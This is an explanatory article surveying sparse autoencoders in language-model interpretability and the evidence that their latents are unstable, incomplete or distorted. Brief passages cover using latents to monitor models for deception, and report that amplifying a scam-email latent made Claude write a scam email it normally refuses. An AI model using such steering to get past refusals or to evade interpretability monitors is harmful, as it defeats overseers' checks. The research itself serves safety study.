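# Critiques of sparse autoencoders in mechanistic interpretability and the case for other methods

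## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why did interpretability researchers adopt it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't write the program that the finished model runs. Training produces it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every arithmetic step, but it is much harder to tell why those steps produce a good translation or a false statement.

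A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network. It rewrites that activity as a short list of entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, a bug in code, or flattery. From 2023, SAEs became interpretability researchers' favourite tool, and the leading AI companies trained them on their own models. Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs deserved that status, and much of the disagreement stems from assumptions built into the method from the start.

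### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) part, which works on each token separately. At any point in the model, the state for a given token is a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers talk about directions in "activation space" because an activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

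The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token as it enters and every later term is what one component has added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because the stream is a plain sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed.

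Each MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each place in the longer list is a neuron, with one activation value per token. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons seem like the natural thing to study. The residual stream's axes aren't special in this way, since one could rotate them, adjust the weights to match, and have exactly the same model.

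Neurons proved to be a poor unit for explaining a model's behaviour, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and they call one that responds to a single recognisable thing monosemantic. Knowing that a polysemantic neuron is active isn't enough to tell which of those things activated it.

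One way around the problem is to look at combinations of neurons. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model is supposed to represent, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The best-known evidence predates transformers. In models that assign a vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Researchers have never agreed on exactly what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and tentatively preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear hypothesis, in which directions are the best description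 of every concept, from a weak version, in which they suit only some.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents features as overlapping directions, which lets it store more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But Barez and colleagues point out that polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Superposition remains a hypothesis about real language models, and work from 2026 has challenged the premise that individual neurons can't be interpreted.

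### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows the benefit and the drawback of letting feature directions overlap. Three features, A, B and C, can fit in a two-dimensional space if their directions are arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the arrows for whichever features are present. Projecting the activation onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of that feature. An arrow projected onto itself gives 1, but projected onto either of the other two it gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. This leakage is known as interference.

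| Features present | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A occurs alone, B and C give false readings of −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When A and B occur together, the ReLU still removes the false reading for C, but A and B register at half their true strength. When all three occur, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero. So the scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If each occurs on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, B or C accompanies A only about 2% of the time.

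Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero most of the time, and trained a network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, using $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so $W^\top W x$ is the set of readings in the table. With two dimensions and five features of unequal importance that were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, it arranged all five in a regular pentagon. For three equal features, the best layout is the equilateral triangle above. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never improves the network's performance. The networks in the main demonstrations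 had at most a few dozen units, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real models.

Superposition also makes it harder to work backwards from an activation to its features. The activation (1, 0) from earlier could come from A at strength 1. It could also come from A at 2, B at 1 and C at 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out, or from infinitely many other combinations. To single out the first, we have to assume that few features are present at once.

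### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The sparse autoencoder turns that assumption into a training objective. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after forcing it through a narrow middle layer. In an SAE, the middle layer is usually much wider than the input, but only a few of its entries may be active at once.

In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into $F$ numbers:

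$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned detector, $d_i$ is the direction that goes with it, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. The full set of $d_i$ is the dictionary. Most papers call its entries "features", but that word assumes they correspond to features of the model, which critics question, so the neutral term is "latent".

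Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

over a very large number of activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is the L1 penalty, a charge on total latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the charge is. In the three-arrow example, the recipe "A at 1" costs 1 and the recipe "A at 2, B at 1, C at 1" costs 4, so the penalty favours the sparse explanation. The length $\|d_i\|$ closes a loophole: without it, training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, and so escape the charge while leaving the output unchanged. Nothing in the formula mentions meaning. An SAE learns to rebuild activations cheaply, and researchers hope that the cheapest dictionary is also the one that matches the model's features.

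Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active at once. Gradient-based training cannot penalise L0 directly, because a count does not change when a latent's value changes slightly. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute, but it causes shrinkage. It penalises the size of each latent's activity as well as its presence, so it pushes latents below their proper strength. Two later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero, so the designer picks L0 in advance. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaving values above the threshold unchanged and setting the rest to zero. Training it requires an approximate gradient, because the jump at the threshold has no useful slope.

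All three leave some reconstruction error, which affects the model more than one would expect from its raw size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing the residual stream at one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40, which shows that the reconstruction had lost information the model was using.

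### Reading and testing latents

A trained SAE produces thousands of unlabeled directions, too many for anyone to label by hand, so automated interpretation uses a language model to label them. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, GPT-4 read five text fragments on which a latent was highly active and wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on ten other fragments. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the higher-scoring ones included a latent for words beginning with "w".

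A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as polite and rude sentences. It also yields a direction, but only for a property that someone has already thought of and collected examples for. An SAE needs no labels, and much of its appeal was that it might find properties nobody had thought to look for.

Researchers test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by intervening on it. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. The vector can be a latent's direction or come from another method. Ablation means removing a latent's contribution, or switching off a whole component, and measuring what the model can no longer do.

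### From toy models to production models

Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders to neuroscience and signal processing in the 1990s, when researchers found that sparse dictionaries learned from natural images resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed this kind of dictionary learning as one of three ways to address superposition. The others were to build models without superposition and to combine that with dictionary learning.

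Anthropic's team tried the first approach and abandoned it. They trained models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example in which one on/off neuron helps predict the next token in a text with four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for one context, the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Minimizing loss therefore produces the ambiguous neuron. This result left analyzing models after training as the practical option, and it showed that superposition cannot be the only source of polysemanticity.

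They chose the SAE over classical dictionary-learning algorithms because it scales to billions of activations and because its encoder is weak, about as simple as one of the model's own MLP layers. A more powerful search procedure might find structure that the model itself cannot access. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already published an interim report on the same idea, and two full papers followed in the autumn of 2023.

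Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096. Their main example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mix of non-English languages, so someone examining neurons one at a time would have missed it. An SAE trained on a second model that differed only in its random initialization learned a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

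Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked those latents, so they also had an annotator score a wider sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not form a guess. The annotator was one of the paper's own authors and the sample covered only 162 latents and neurons, but latents were also easier to explain in a larger automated test using Anthropic's model Claude. Swapping in the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised treating both figures with considerable caution, since capturing the last few per cent may require very many more latents.

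Cunningham and colleagues, working mostly outside the big companies, applied the method to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with several layers. Their main dictionaries had only twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions, or 1,024 for the smaller model. In automated scoring, these latents beat individual axes, random directions, and two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The margin was wide in the early layers but minimal by the end of the model, and the lead over independent component analysis was gone by layer 4. The researchers also tested sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, whom the model must name. Replacing a few latents with their values from a sentence about other people changed the prediction more than replacing the same number of principal components.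 A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics card, which partly explains why the method spread so quickly.

Both papers studied models far too weak to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the public summary of the first paper, said the next main obstacle looked like "engineering rather than science", and researchers did that engineering within a year.

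In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported training three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many latents were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on the name in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others were active on scam emails, sycophantic praise, and discussions of deception or of seeking power. When the researchers increased the activation of the scam-email latent, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. The paper also reported that the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and that 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active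 in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Anthropic introduced the research to the public by letting people talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The company took this as a sign that it was beginning to understand how language models work. The demonstration was good evidence that the latent's direction influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence that the dictionary as a whole is the right way to decompose the model, since researchers can also steer a model with directions they find by other means.

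A few weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced the TopK design to language-model SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved smoothly and predictably as dictionaries grew, and they found ways to keep nearly all latents in use even at that size. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) highlight a latent from the GPT-4 work that responds to remarks that people have flaws.

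Neither company's production model was open to outsiders, and few academic groups could afford to train a full set of SAEs on a large model. To address this, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) in August 2024. It provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2 and 9 billion parameters), and for selected layers of the 27B version. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, followed in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes. These releases let students download a trained SAE instead of training one, and made much of the later research possible, including critical work.

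### What researchers hoped SAEs would do for safety

The biggest hope was to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and testing its outputs cannot provide that confidence because no test covers every situation. With a full list, researchers could make claims about all the features at once, including claims about dangers nobody had foreseen. For deception, Elhage and colleagues had in mind the claim that the relevant features take no part in certain computations. They did not expect a model to lack those features entirely, since any model that can follow a detective story must represent deceit somehow. Cunningham and colleagues call this use of a full list "enumerative safety" and describe it as an ambitious dream. They hoped SAEs would be a step toward it.

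Other hoped-for uses required only a partial dictionary. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results, it suggested that the techniques might let developers monitor a deployed model for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving its user, steer it towards better conduct, or remove a dangerous subject from it. The techniques might also serve as a "test set for safety", used to find problems that remain inside a model after ordinary training has removed all those visible in its behaviour. And if latents were the right parts, researchers could trace how they combine and reconstruct whole chains of computation.

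The researchers were more cautious than some of their admirers. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of a latent for deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Anthropic acknowledged that finding a full set of features with the methods of the time would take far more computing power than training the model had, and that it had not yet shown that the safety-related latents could make a model safer. Researchers have since tested each of these hopes.

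## Do sparse autoencoders find stable and complete units?

Researchers who hope to list every feature in a model with an SAE assume that the model has a definite set of features and that the SAE's latents match them. These assumptions lead to four testable predictions, and tests have not fully supported any of them. SAEs trained separately on the same activations should learn matching dictionaries. A larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one, plus whatever the smaller one had no room for. A latent for some property should be active whenever that property is present. Reconstruction error should shrink towards zero as dictionaries grow.

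Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains no unit that can be divided into simpler ones.

### Larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a broad latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower latents in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Splitting does little harm in itself, since the most useful level of detail depends on the purpose, but it means there is no obvious point at which a list of features is complete.

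Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE only splits up what a smaller one already contains. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Then they copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If a copied latent improves the reconstructions, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they class it as novel. If it makes them worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the stitched SAE adds it twice.

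Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers counted a latent in the 1,536-latent SAE as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the 768-latent SAE (parallel directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). By this rule, 657 latents were novel. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text containing that phrase.

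A small dictionary can be expected to be incomplete. The remaining latents are a bigger problem for the idea of canonical units, because some of them resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with colours and shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, and a blue square then activates two of them. An SAE with room for nine can learn one latent per combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser, even though the model itself has no "blue square" feature.

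To look for such compounds, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

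This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are compounds, but it doesn't identify the simple parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it has the same bias toward sparse combinations as any other SAE, so its latents may be compounds too. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

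### Different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the seed differed. They used a standard algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if its detector and its direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

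Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight runs. Some of these latents looked meaningful. A language model described one as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in another run responded to stray characters inside longer words. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found in two separately trained models may therefore not be typical.

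The amount of overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. It fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents recurred in L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Deleting unstable latents from the reconstruction barely affected its quality or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Deleting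 stable latents did substantial damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

Individually, the unstable latents rarely reappear, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 features whose directions all lay in a single plane. Any two non-parallel directions are enough to describe a position in a plane. There are endless such pairs, and different runs produced different ones. The latents for the 80 ordinary features reappeared almost every time, and those for the other 20 only about a quarter of the time.

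The seed problem is therefore milder than the 30% figure suggests for someone who wants the main contents of a layer, but it remains serious for anyone who wants a complete list. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and the target of a safety audit may well be rare. Longer training doesn't solve the problem, because when Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

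### Feature absorption

Different training runs could agree perfectly and still all make the same mistake, and the training objective encourages at least one such mistake. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it in *A is for Absorption* while looking for latents that detect a word's first letter, which is easy to check. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, latent 6510 appeared to respond to words starting with S, and was active on most of them but not on "short". A different latent, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants.

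The researchers trained a linear probe to find the model's "starts with S" direction. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", was only about a fifth as well aligned with this direction as latent 6510, the general "starts with S" latent. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Ablating it made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but had almost no effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from it. They call this failure feature absorption because the latent for "short" had taken over part of the general latent's role.

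A small calculation shows why training produces it. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The word "sun" has the activation $s$, and the word "short" has $s + t$. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct both activations exactly.

| Dictionary | Cost of "sun" | Cost of "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for $s$ and $t$ | L0 = 1, L1 = 1 | L0 = 2, L1 = 2 |
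| One latent for $s$, one for $s + t$ | L0 = 1, L1 = 1 | L0 = 1, L1 ≈ 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "starts with S" latent uses $s - t$ as its detector. Its activity is 1 on "sun" but 0 on "short", where the two parts cancel. The merged latent has the unit-length direction $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activity of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The second dictionary is sparser by either measure, so training favours the error. Chanin and colleagues prove a version in which the merged direction can be longer without penalty, so L1 falls from 2 to 1. Partial absorption also lowers the loss, so training can move towards the error in small steps.

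The same incentive arises whenever one property implies another. In a test with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one). Absorption was weaker when the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, with the general latent's activation dropping from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

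Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption got worse as dictionaries became wider and sparser. No SAE latent matched the linear probe at detecting first letters. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. It also covers only spelling, so the rate for more abstract properties could be higher or lower.

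Safety researchers could be misled by a latent that seems to track deception in every example they inspect but doesn't activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that splitting and absorption are each reason not to treat an inactive latent as proof that the information is absent.

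### Hedging and the wrong L0

Absorption grows with the width of the dictionary, but narrowing the dictionary causes a different error, as *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, a latent can lower the reconstruction error by blending in some of a related feature. Suppose that feature A occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with feature B in another 10%, that B never occurs alone, and that the SAE has a single latent. A latent pointing exactly at A leaves an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards B lowers the error to 0.07. A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent is active no more often than the pure one.

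The researchers looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by training SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, adding 64 new latents to each, and continuing training. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. This happened at every width, most strongly at 4,096 latents and below. In a separate case study, they added one latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

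Hedging occurs whenever features are correlated and the autoencoder has too few latents to represent them all, and both conditions almost certainly hold in language models. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

The features an SAE learns also depend on L0, the number of latents that may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, though researchers had usually treated it as a matter of preference in trading sparsity against accuracy. They trained SAEs with different L0 values on artificial data built from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 5, every latent was a blend of features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were blends.

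Initialising an SAE with the true features does not help if L0 is too low. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, the researchers initialised the SAE this way and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from the true features. The blended latents contained a positive amount of any feature that tended to occur with the main one, and a negative amount of any feature that tended not to. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

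This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. With L0 set to 5 in the 50-feature test, this method would have favored the blended SAE, which had an error of 2.73, over an SAE containing exactly the true features, which had an error of 4.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to choose a better L0. Latents that blend the same features have directions that are more similar than they should be, so the researchers average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents and look for the L0 that minimizes it. In artificial data, this method found the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, it found the L0 at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers. The researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. However, the artificial tests assume that activations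 are sums of separate directions. If that is only partly true of language models, a "correct" L0 may not exist for them.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE could miss much of what a model computes even if all its features are genuine. Researchers usually check for this by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen, as Cunningham and colleagues did with Pythia-70M. On one common scale, 100% means no loss of prediction quality and 0% means the model does as badly as it would with the activation set to zero. Leask and colleagues report both this score and the raw reconstruction error for their GPT-2 SAEs, which all have roughly 35 to 44 latents active at a time.

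| Latents | Mean squared error | Prediction quality recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

A score of 98% makes the SAE look better than it is, because a score of zero means the model has lost everything it computed up to that layer. The last two rows are also discouraging, since doubling the dictionary raised the score by just 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI's team had seen reconstruction error flatten in a similar way. The curve that best fitted their results levelled off above zero, which suggests that no dictionary of this kind, however large, would capture everything.

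In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activations that SAEs leave unexplained, which they called "dark matter". For each of several hundred SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the original activation. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, which would not be possible if the errors were random. A linear probe predicted the size of the error even better. Large SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as small ones.

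The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that a larger SAE would learn. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes in the middle layers of the Gemma models when L0 was held fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this part alone, the reconstructions were poor and the latents were harder to interpret. It accounts for a share of the lost prediction quality proportional to its size, so the model does use it. A better search for the right latents reduced it only slightly, so the SAE's simple encoder is not the main cause. Some of it may be structure that doesn't consist of single directions.

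Wes Gurnee found that an SAE's errors damage the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found no such difference when it compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. The errors therefore seem no more harmful than other realistic changes of that size, but the model still loses information it was using.

### Repairs

The best-known attempt to fix absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda introduced in 2025. One version has 32,768 latents and is trained so that the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 can each rebuild the activation without the rest. The first 128 latents can't rely on a specialised latent to represent "short", because that latent is outside their group. This pushes general properties into the early latents and discourages gaps in them.

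But the inner groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they suffer from hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to play the two errors off against each other. Absorption puts a negative amount of the specific feature into the general latent's detector, and hedging puts in a positive amount, so the right mixture should cancel out. They gave each group its own weight in the loss:

$$\sum_{m} \beta_m \left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

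Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty and $\beta_m$ is the group's weight. Equal weights give an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and putting weight only on the outermost group gives a standard SAE. In an artificial example, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, setting each group's weight to three quarters of the next larger group's improved several benchmark scores over both of those designs, though one score got worse. Both errors remained, and Chanin and colleagues do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

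Orthogonal SAEs (Korznikov et al., 2025) push the latents' directions apart during training. This fits the calculation above, in which a latent that has absorbed "starts with S" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) observes that Matryoshka and orthogonal SAEs both keep the standard encoder, in which a latent's activity depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction. Most modern transformers rescale activations before each layer processes them, so their length matters little to the model's computation. The paper's encoder therefore bases a latent's activity mainly on direction. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the accuracy of classifiers built on a single latent from 0.667 to 0.813. The new dictionary contains more recognisable concepts but is no more complete, since the SAE still explained only 77% of the variance.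 The share of latents that a language model judged interpretable also stayed at about 20%.

To reduce seed instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The resulting SAEs were much more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as usual, but each one required training several others first. In a position paper, Song and colleagues urge the field to treat consistency between runs as a standard. That would be a useful check, but an SAE can pass it and still have other flaws. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, SAEs with the L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained only 83% of the variance, versus 89% for comparable TopK SAEs. Absorption could also go unnoticed, since the training objective rewards it in every run. Lamsiyah and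 colleagues caution that a latent's recurrence does not show that researchers have understood its meaning.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to replace the mix of existing tests with a single goal. They say that latents should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units", in which each latent stands for one concept and each concept has one latent. They derive five criteria from this goal: no duplicate latents, no missing concepts, one concept per latent, no latents that never activate, and few active latents per input. They score more than 600 SAEs from seven design families, including Matryoshka SAEs.

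Their main addition is to look separately at the latents that account for most of an SAE's activity, since averages over a whole dictionary can hide problems there. A language model used a description of each latent to rank three texts by how active the latent would be on each. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the others. The gap was small, and two of the seven designs did not show it, but it was 4 points for Matryoshka SAEs. Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent was active around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but adding either one's direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output, so the two latents would count as one unit if units were counted by their effects.

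## Is a model's activity really a list of linear features?

Zhang and Wang's criteria, like most of the proposed repairs, assume that a model's activity consists of separate units, each with one direction and one meaning. Some critics doubt that such units exist, or that activations alone could reveal them. If they are right, training SAEs better will help only to a limited extent.

### The strong feature hypothesis

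Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argued that SAE research often relies on a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, accepted that models represent many features as directions. But the plan to list every feature also assumes that all, or nearly all, of what the model represents takes the form of directions, and that a person can understand what each direction means in isolation. If both assumptions hold, as the strong feature hypothesis claims, a large enough dictionary completely describes the model.

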